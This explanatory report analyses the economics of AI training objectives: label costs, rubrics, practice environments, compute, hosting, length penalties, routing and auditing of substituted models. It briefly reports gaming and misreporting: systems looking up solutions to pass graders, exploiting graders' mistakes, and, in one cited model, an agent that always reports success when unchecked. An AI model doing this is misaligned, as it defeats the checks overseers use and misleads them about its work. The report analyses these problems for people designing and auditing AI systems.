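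Battigalli and Maggi's earlier paper, *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), describes two ways a contract can be incomplete. It leaves discretion if it doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail, and it is rigid if its obligations don't vary enough with circumstances. A rubric that asks for "a fair resolution" leaves discretion. One that forbids any refund after 30 days is rigid, because it omits exceptions such as faulty goods to save the cost of describing them. Discretion harms the principal in the 2008 model because the agent always prefers the opposite of what the principal wants. A language model's common sense should make discretion less harmful to the firm.

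The principal can also postpone writing the objective. Battigalli and Maggi compare a contingent clause, written once, with a series of "spot" clauses that the parties rewrite as circumstances change. Contingent clauses do better when circumstances vary a lot or the relationship lasts a long time, because the parties would otherwise keep paying to describe the same actions. In intermediate cases, it can be best to start with a fixed clause and replace it with a contingent one later. In their model, the parties see the circumstances before they write each spot clause. A developer usually can't, since the system answers a customer before anyone at the firm has read the request. Battigalli and Maggi note that contingent clauses are worthwhile in more cases if the parties must write before they know the circumstances.

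Parties also have a reason besides cost to leave gaps in a contract. *More Is Less* argues that adding a clause for another contingency gives them a new reference point, which can hinder renegotiation in situations the clause doesn't cover. This matters for a contract between a developer and its client, but hardly for a reward function, because the system in training doesn't bargain over it.

### The price of a judgement

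A principal can judge the answers the system gives instead of describing good answers in advance. The AEI essay, drawing on work by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, points out that a party who pays only to verify what happens does not pay for contingencies that never arise.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgement from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. The gap has widened since 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one.

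AI judges often work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model first criticises and revises its own answers using principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", and developers train it on the revisions. A model then uses a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace those of human raters. The principal pays people once to write the principles, then pays only for the computing power used for each extra judgement.

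Lee and colleagues tested whether the cheaper labels produced worse systems. They trained small language models from Google's PaLM 2 family on preferences from either people or a larger PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators then compared these models with a baseline trained only on example answers.

| Task | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
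| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The order of two answers can sway a model's choice, so Lee and colleagues asked the AI judge about every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, which added to the cost.

*HRLAIF* (2024) found that a basic AI labeller was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A multi-stage procedure for multiple-choice and mathematics problems raised overall accuracy by 9.75 per cent, and increased the cost of labelling nine answers to a prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Three human annotators cost ¥6.3 to label a single pair of answers. *SCOPE* (2026) lists other known faults of AI judges, including a bias towards text in their own style.

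*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a rule of thumb: human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements have little noise but more bias. More data reduces noise but not bias. If a judge has bias b and noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of n independent judgements is

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose the error from n judgements is b² + σ²/n, where b is the judge's bias and σ is its noise. A human judgement costs $1, with b = 0 and σ = 1, and an AI judgement costs one cent, with b = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. For $5, five human judgements give an error of 0.20 and 500 AI judgements give 0.16. For $20, the human error falls to 0.05 and the AI error stays at 0.16. This fits the textbook's advice to begin with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as the operation grows. The formula leaves out overoptimisation, which makes a judge's bias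 more harmful.

Cheap labels also add less than their price suggests. At these prices, $300,000 buys 300,000 human comparisons or 30 million AI ones. Even if the AI labels are just as accurate, a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 16 per cent under the rule of Aouad and colleagues, leaving aside the divergence limit and the share of relevant answers.

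A principal can get more from a fixed number of human judgements by carefully choosing which pairs of outputs people compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared ways of choosing these pairs. When labels were scarce, the best method used the format of a Swiss chess tournament and picked the pairings expected to give the most information. It significantly outperformed all the others, including the usual random pairing.

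### Human judges for the hard cases

Many pairs are easy enough for an AI judge, so a principal can save human effort for the rest. A human label is worth buying if the chance that the AI label is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong label, exceeds the extra price. If a wrong label costs the principal $4 and a reliable human label costs $1 more than an AI label, people should label the pairs that the AI has more than a 25 per cent chance of getting wrong. It is difficult to find those pairs without first paying people to label everything.

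*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, uses a reward model to choose which pairs of answers people should label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the other answer. A large gap suggests that the label is correct, while a small one suggests a hard case. Where the other answer scores much higher, GPT-4o has probably made a mistake, so the method reverses the label. People label some of the doubtful pairs, a new reward model trains on their labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the cycle repeats. The human labels appear several times in the training data so that the more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them.

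Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets that already had human labels, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. They measured how often the reward model's preferences matched people's on separate test pairs, then trained language models on the resulting labels. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared those models' answers with answers generated before preference training.

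| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's agreement with people | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Win rate: AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate: same number of human labels, at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate: targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate: all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

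For 100,000 pairs at the 2026 prices, full human labelling would cost at least $100,000, while the mixed scheme would cost about $7,000 for labels, plus the computing power to retrain the reward model. In the experiment, quality did not fall with the mixed labels, which beat the all-human ones by about two points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, which removes noisy human labels as well as AI mistakes. But an AI judge decided the win rates, so a small lead could partly reflect its biases.

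The scheme needs new human labels. Without them, five rounds of retraining left agreement on the conversations at about 75 per cent. Choosing the right pairs also matters, as the results with random labels show. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and AI feedback, because they added AI labels to human ones but didn't direct people to the cases that were hard for the AI.

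The system trained only on AI labels did no better on the conversations than it had before preference training, whereas Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback worked well for helpful dialogue. The two studies used different labellers, training methods and evaluators, so a cheap judge that works in one set-up may not work in another. A principal can test the judge inexpensively against a small sample of human labels.

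The same approach works with two AI judges. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a cheap reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger model that reasons at length before deciding.

### Rubrics and graded steps

Developers usually write a separate rubric for each prompt, which brings back some of the writing cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces instructions for a model that writes rubrics for science questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Some developers save money by writing a general rubric for a whole field and having a model adapt it to each prompt.

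Another of the book's examples shows how easily a detailed rubric can omit a requirement. The prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric's ten criteria cover matters such as the number of artefacts, their cultures and periods, and the clarity of the writing, but not whether the artefacts are obscure, so a list of famous pieces could earn full marks.

For tasks with a known solution, the principal can grade either the final answer alone or every step that leads to it. Grading the final answer takes one check, however long the solution is, but a lucky guess scores as well as sound reasoning. Grading every step of 10,000 solutions with 20 steps each takes 200,000 judgements, which would cost at least $200,000 if people made them and up to $2,000 if an AI model did. Grading each step catches faulty reasoning, but also gives the system 20 chances per solution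 to exploit the grader's mistakes.

On-policy distillation gives even finer feedback. The system writes an answer, and a "teacher" model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A cheaper version needs no separate teacher, because the same model writes an answer given only the question and then scores it with access to a correct solution. In the textbook's example, that solution comes from the system's own attempts, so training skips any problem the system never solves.

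### Practice environments

AI systems that use software practise in environments, which may be copies of a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a shopping website. Each task has an instruction and a grader. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. They report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, simpler website copies cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

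The more tasks an environment supports, the less it costs per task. If a copy of Slack costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks that cost another $1,000 each, the total is $2,000 per task. Coding environments often support only one task, but copying a repository is relatively cheap.

Much of the money goes on making the score trustworthy. Systems have looked up solutions online or found them in later versions of the code, and one founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against this takes "many many iterations". The tasks also can't be too hard or too easy, because the usual training methods rely on differences between attempts at the same task. If the system never succeeds at a task, the task may be impossible, and the builder may have to pay an expert to check by trying it without seeing the solution.

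Even a trustworthy check can miss part of what the principal wants. Programs that pass the same unit tests can differ in how well they are designed. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports that its users care about communication style and the right amount of effort, but that existing benchmarks measure these poorly. Covering combinations of tools also adds cost, which may grow faster than the number of tools.

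Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should buy fewer, better tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its arithmetic partly supports it. By its estimate, which Barber and Denain quote, developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task in training. A $200 task therefore costs $2,600 in total, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the $2,000 task needs to be only about 1.7 times as useful to justify its price.

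The cost changes if a machine writes the tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 3,500 H100 hours and $2,800 in commercial model fees to generate its environments and tasks. At $2 per H100 hour, the total would be about $9,800, enough to buy 5 to 49 tasks at the usual prices. Mechanize objects that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker signals.

Applied to 10,000 prompts or tasks, these prices give the following rough comparison.

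| Proxy | Cost | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | close to zero | harm that users can't see or notice only later |
| Human comparisons | $10,000 to over $100,000 | faults that raters miss |
| AI comparisons against principles | under $100 | anything the principles omit; the judge's own biases |
| AI grading of 20 steps each | up to $2,000 | errors that look like sound reasoning |
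| Expert-built tasks with rubrics or checks | $2m to $20m | qualities that no criterion or test covers |

The cost in the last row is spread over many attempts, because the system can try the same task repeatedly. If a task costs $1,000 to build and the system attempts it 1,000 times, the building cost is $1 per graded attempt, about as much as a human comparison. Mathematics problems with known answers are much cheaper, since they often need no environment.

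### Computing power

Computing power for training used to go almost entirely to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), later training on examples and rewards took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or under 0.2 per cent. At the report's rate of $2 an hour, that is $10,000. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, can now take a far larger share. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training took more computing power than pretraining the base model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts post-training's share at 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor builds on base models that other developers pretrained, so these figures may not be typical of a laboratory that trains its own.

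Studies differ on the best way to split a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to experiments with small models and found that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found in a simplified mathematical model that this share should rise at first and then fall, with pretraining always getting the most. Both hold the objective fixed, so neither shows how much more a principal should spend on computing power after buying a better grader.

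The choice of grader also affects the computing bill directly. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the computation in reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and running the grader. For G attempts at one prompt, the cost is roughly

G(a + v) + u,

where a is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of grading it and u the cost of the update. Suppose G = 16, a = 1 and u = 16. With a simple program as grader, v is close to zero and the total is 32. With an AI judge that costs as much to run as the system itself, v = 1 and the total is 48, so the same budget covers a third fewer prompts.

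Hard tasks need more attempts. A system that solves a task 2 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 73 per cent chance in 64. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. For their cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15 to 35 per cent.

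The final training run is only part of the cost, because developers also pay for experiments to find out what works. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model that would cost about $2.75 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, and whose developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including all their stages, made up 9.6 per cent of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and more recently 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. The rest includes basic research and models that the companies never released, so a principal can't attribute all of it to one objective. But an unfamiliar objective is likely to need more trial runs than a familiar one.

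The largest developers spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer on that scale can afford expensive tasks if they make its computing power more productive.

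A small firm that rents its training, by contrast, could easily spend more on the grader than on the training. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour for training o4-mini, a model from 2025. A 100-hour run would cost $10,000, as much as 5 to 50 practice tasks.

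## What it costs to host a system, and objectives that count that cost

Training costs come before release, while hosting costs recur with every request. A host pays for the tokens the model reads, which include the user's message and any documents or instructions attached to it, and for the tokens it writes, which include any reasoning before the answer. For R requests,

hosting cost = R × (n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out),

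where n_in and n_out are the tokens read and written per request, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives some typical figures. The average query on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and a request from a coding agent has about 25,000 input tokens. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, the bills are roughly as follows.

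| Work | Tokens read / written | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average query | 6,000 / 800 | $0.008 | $0.06 |
| One step by a coding agent | 25,000 / 1,000 | $0.024 | $0.18 |
| A task of 50 such steps | 1.25m / 50,000 | $1.20 | $9.00 |

Most of the agent's bill is for reading, because the agent rereads the conversation so far at every step. Hosts can store the results of earlier reading in a KV cache and charge less for reusing them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) released a benchmark coding workload in which over 95 per cent of the input comes from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual input price, the cost of the 50-step task on Kimi K2.6 falls from $1.20 to about $0.35.

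The price of a token also depends on how many people use the model at once. To write each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, moving the data needed to write 1,000 tokens for each of B users takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. That is 869 milliseconds of rack time for a single user, but only about 1.5 milliseconds per user for 870 users. Beyond that number, computation becomes the limit and extra users no longer lower the cost per token. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is reached at about 130 users, which is one reason long agent sessions are expensive to serve. A principal who trains a special model for a small group of users may therefore pay more per token than customers of a popular model of the same size.

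### Expected use and the size of the model

Hosting costs more than training once the number of requests exceeds the training cost divided by the hosting cost per request. Suppose a principal spends $2 million on practice tasks and training. At $0.008 a request, hosting would cost as much after 250 million requests, which would take the software firm with a million requests a year 250 years. If each of the firm's requests is a 50-step task at $1.20, it would take 20 months. A consumer service that answers a billion average queries a day would spend $8 million a day on hosting. A developer that runs its own models pays less than these prices because they include a profit margin. Epoch AI guesses that the margin is about half the price for OpenAI's models.

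A principal who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that most large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size. They trained their model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. That ratio became a rule of thumb, but it is based only on the cost of training.

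Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and serving takes about two. Suppose a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla by training on 3.6 trillion tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token served | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |

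The smaller model takes 29 per cent more computation to train than the larger one but half as much to serve, so it uses less computation in total after serving about 2.4 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, a rate that would reach that total in 33 minutes.

Sardana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, built this calculation into the scaling laws. As expected use approaches the amount of training text, the best choice shifts towards smaller models trained for longer. They also trained small models, whose quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, they found that the usual way of fitting the Chinchilla formula overestimates the benefit of extra text in such long runs, so a principal who relies on it will train too briefly or expect too much of the small model.

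Later work considered other factors that affect hosting costs. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) uses more than 60 small trained models to account for architecture and response time as well as size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that reasoning at length also shifts the best balance between model size and training data. A model with half the parameters saves nothing on output if it has to write twice as many tokens to reach the same answer. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes training far beyond 20 tokens per parameter as a common and deliberate choice for models that will serve many requests.

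### Cheaper tasks and larger bills

The cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance becomes available, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

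Other measures show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the list prices of hundreds of models for capability and found that they fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with estimates from 29 to 59 per cent under other reasonable methods. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, since existing models' prices barely changed.

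The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so their figure suits a principal who switches models whenever a cheaper one will do. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale and is closer to the list prices a typical buyer faces. Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but those data use token counts from a single date and include few of the cheapest models, so they can't refute the 13-fold figure. Benchmark questions are also better defined than a principal's real work, where retries and human review add costs that may fall more slowly.

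Total spending can still rise, because it is the price multiplied by the quantity. If the price per token falls by 40 per cent in a year and the number of tokens grows tenfold, spending grows sixfold. Epoch AI's rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

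Some of the extra use comes from tasks that were previously too expensive to automate. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks a month worth at least $1 each and a million worth at least 10 cents. When the cost of a task falls from $1 to 10 cents, the firm's potential bill rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a month, but the firm is better off. Each task can also use more tokens when an agent carries it out than when a model gives a single answer. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents use 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people use 1.4 trillion, although much of the agents' total comes from rereading cached prompts, which is cheap.

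Supply is also growing, but more slowly than demand. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Both are well below the tenfold growth in demand, though the comparison is loose because the demand figures mix large and small models, and better small models can take over work from large ones. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive to use if demand keeps growing faster than supply, even as everyday tasks get cheaper on small models. It estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing for training and hosting in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

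### Charging the system for its tokens

An objective that rewards only correct answers gives the system no reason to be brief. If a longer chain of reasoning is even slightly more likely to end in the right answer, training favours it, whatever it costs to host. A principal can correct this by putting the cost into the score:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token.

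The decision rule gives a natural value for λ. If a correct answer is worth V to the principal and a token costs p, the net benefit of a request is V × correctness − p × tokens. Dividing by V gives the reward above, with λ = p/V, so the right penalty depends on the application. The software firm loses $50 on a mishandled request and pays $4 per million tokens, so its λ is 0.00000008, and it should accept 10,000 extra tokens if they raise accuracy by at least 0.08 percentage points. If an answer is worth 10 cents and the model costs $30 per million tokens, λ is 0.0003, and 1,000 extra tokens must raise accuracy by 30 percentage points to pay for themselves.

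A customer's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as about the slowest speed users accept, 10,000 tokens take nearly five minutes and cost 4 cents on Kimi K2.6. If the customer's time is worth 10 cents a minute, the delay costs 48 cents. A principal that cares about its customers' time should therefore use a higher λ when someone is waiting than when an agent works overnight.

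To see what too high a penalty does, suppose the chance of a correct answer after T tokens is 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ (tau) is larger for harder problems. The reward is highest at T = τ ln(1/(λτ)), where accuracy is 1 − λτ. If λτ is 1 or more, the best policy is to write no reasoning. The table compares an easy problem with τ = 1,000 and a hard one with τ = 10,000.

| λ | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy |
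|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4,605 | 99% | 23,026 | 90% |
| 0.00005 | 2,996 | 95% | 6,931 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 2,303 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the penalty makes the system stop solving hard problems long before its accuracy on easy ones falls much. Average accuracy can hide this. If only 5 per cent of requests are hard, overall accuracy at the highest penalty is still about 86 per cent, although the system fails every hard request. A principal who tunes λ should check accuracy separately for easy and hard requests, especially if the hard requests are the valuable ones.

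In *ThinkPrune*, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a simple length penalty on small reasoning models. They set a token limit during reinforcement learning and cut off any attempt that exceeded it, so an unfinished answer earned no reward. Attempts within the limit incurred no length penalty. After training under one limit, they lowered it and trained again. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a model with 1.5 billion parameters halved the length of its reasoning while its performance dropped by only 2 per cent.

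Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a correct answer is worth. If the original reasoning took 10,000 tokens at $4 per million, halving it saves 2 cents per answer. Losing two percentage points of accuracy costs, on average, 2% of the value of a correct answer, so the shorter reasoning is worth using only if a correct answer is worth less than $1. Counting the time saved could raise that threshold considerably.

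Moonshot used a softer penalty for its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025. The system makes several attempts at each problem, and training adjusts the reward of an attempt with n tokens by

0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. If these are 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, a correct answer gains 0.5 at the short end and loses 0.5 at the long end. A wrong answer can lose reward for length but never gains any for brevity, so the system can't profit from quick guesses. Because the penalty compares attempts at the same problem, a hard problem that always needs many tokens doesn't suffer for it.

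Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning at first, so it began training without the penalty and added it later. A version of the model trained further for brevity scored 60.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length version scored 77.5 per cent. Brevity reduced accuracy much more here than in *ThinkPrune*, though the two models started from very different levels.

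A training penalty also fixes the trade-off at the token prices that applied during training. If tokens later get cheaper, the right λ falls, but the system has already learned to be brief. Many developers therefore also offer settings that control how long a model reasons on each request.

### Choosing the effort for each request

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, writes the cost of one request as

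C = p_m × n + λL + c_v × v.

The first term is model m's price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, n. In the second, L is the delay and λ is the cost per unit of delay, whereas λ above was the penalty per token. In the third, v is the level of checking and c_v is the cost per level. The token count grows with the task's difficulty, the depth of thinking and the amount of memory the agent uses. Doubling the depth doubles the tokens and the delay.

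Suppose a difficult request needs 4,000 tokens with brief thinking and 16,000 with deep thinking, and the principal can use a small model at $4 per million tokens or a large one at $30. The choices below assume no checking and use invented success rates and delay costs.

| Setting | Success | Tokens + delay | Net, success worth $0.10 | Net, worth $1 | Net, worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, brief | 50% | 1.6¢ + 2¢ | **$0.01** | $0.46 | $4.96 |
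| Small, deep | 80% | 6.4¢ + 8¢ | −$0.06 | **$0.66** | $7.86 |
| Large, brief | 82% | 12¢ + 6¢ | −$0.10 | $0.64 | $8.02 |
| Large, deep | 95% | 48¢ + 24¢ | −$0.63 | $0.23 | **$8.78** |

The best setting changes with the value of the request even though its difficulty stays the same. A router based only on difficulty would choose the same setting in all three cases.

The same logic applies to checking answers. If a check costs 5 cents and catches half of all mistakes before they reach a customer, and each mistake costs $50, the check saves money whenever more than 0.2 per cent of answers are wrong. If each mistake costs 10 cents, the check can't save money at any error rate. In Su's model, an agent that earns a bonus for success always reports success when nobody checks, so a principal who skips checks also loses the information needed to choose settings well.

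Su tested the choice of settings in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks whose results a program could check. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources on hard tasks raised the success rate on the hardest group from 60 to 100 per cent but cost 4.8 times as much. Su calculates that the extra resources produce more successes per dollar only if the cheaper setting succeeds less than 21 per cent of the time (1 divided by 4.8).

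Successes per dollar is a poor guide, however, for a principal who wants the highest net benefit. If a cheap attempt costs 2 cents, the expensive one costs 7.6 cents more and adds 40 percentage points of success, so it is worth buying whenever a success is worth more than 19 cents. Where a program can check the result cheaply, the principal could also retry the cheap setting. If each cheap attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, a success would take 1.67 attempts on average and cost about 3.3 cents, compared with 9.6 cents for one expensive attempt. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

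OpenAI made this choice automatic for ChatGPT's users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A router sent each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. The router had its own proxy objective, based on training signals that OpenAI said included when users switched models, which answers they preferred and measured correctness.

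The day after GPT-5's launch, Altman said that its switching system had broken for part of the day, which made the model seem "way dumber". Within a week OpenAI had added a menu that let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Altman also reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to the $20 plan. A router can therefore raise the hosting bill. If reasoning answers cost ten times as much as fast ones and their share of requests rises from 1 to 7 per cent, the average cost per request rises by about half.

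In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, so their messages went to the fast model unless they chose reasoning themselves. An unnamed source in the article said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users and that many users did not want to wait for a better answer. Delay, which Su's formula includes, may have mattered as much here as the token bill.

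Developers also change settings when capacity is short. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes complaints in 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after the company lowered the model's default thinking setting and made sessions use up subscribers' limits faster at peak hours. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for extra thinking and the user gets the benefit, so the developer prefers a lower setting than the user does. A developer that charges by the token has the opposite incentive, because longer answers bring in more revenue.

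### Serving a cheaper model than promised

A customer who rents a model usually sees only its answers, so a host can save money by running something cheaper under the same name. The host can use a smaller model or store the parameters at lower precision (quantisation). Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, half what it would at 8 bits, so the chips have half as much data to read for each round of tokens. A host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If the promised model costs 6 cents per query to run and the substitute costs 0.8 cents, replacing a fifth of the answers cuts the host's running costs by 17 per cent.

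Customers can test for this when the promised model's parameters are public. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power, or chance of detection, of 77 per cent against the alterations they tried. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the original. The test can't show why the answers differ, since a software error or an undisclosed saving could produce the same result, and a difference in wording doesn't always mean worse answers.

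Substitution is harder to catch when the host does it for only some requests. Suppose one question always exposes the substitute, and the host uses the substitute for 5 per cent of requests. An auditor who asks that question 50 times still has an 8 per cent chance of missing it. Real questions are less revealing, so the auditor needs many more. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests on text alone did poorly at detecting quantised models and random substitution. A host could also recognise an auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model.

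Tests of which model a host is running work better if the host reveals the probabilities the model gave to each token, because small changes to a model affect those probabilities before they change the text. But many hosts don't reveal them, and a dishonest host could falsify them. Cai and colleagues also consider secure hardware that can certify which model is running. This gives stronger assurance but requires the host's cooperation.

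Closed models are harder to audit because an outside auditor has no trusted copy to compare with. The auditor can record a service's answers over time and look for sudden changes, but can't easily tell whether the host has substituted another model or updated the same one. Even proof of the model's identity wouldn't reveal that a host had cut the model's thinking time. To detect that, a customer would need to track the length and accuracy of answers to a fixed set of difficult questions.

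## Weighing benefit against cost

A principal applies the decision rule from *An economic model for AI governance* differently depending on the kind of choice. When choosing from a short list of objectives, the principal calculates the net value of each and picks the objective with the highest. When choosing an amount, such as how long to train, the principal continues until one more step would cost as much as it brings in. The figures and curves in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates.

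### Choosing between objectives

Over R requests, an objective is worth

R × (benefit per request − hosting cost per request) − training cost.

| Objective | Benefit per request | Hosting per request | Margin | Training | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 | $2m | 2.2m requests |
| B | $1.15 | $0.10 | $1.05 | $6m | 5.7m requests |
| C | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $30m | 20m requests |

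B costs $4 million more to train than A and earns 15 cents more per request, so it becomes more profitable than A above about 26.7 million requests. C costs $24 million more than B and earns 45 cents more per request, so it becomes more profitable than B above about 53.3 million. A profitable objective can still be the wrong choice if another would earn more. At 40 million requests, C would make $30 million, but B would make $36 million. These calculations don't include the three systems' value to the public.

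If the cost of hosting C falls to $0.20, its margin rises to $1.80 and C beats B at 32 million requests or more. If the cost falls below $0.05, B is never the best choice. A principal may therefore spend $24 million more on training because hosting is cheaper, even though the price of training hasn't changed.

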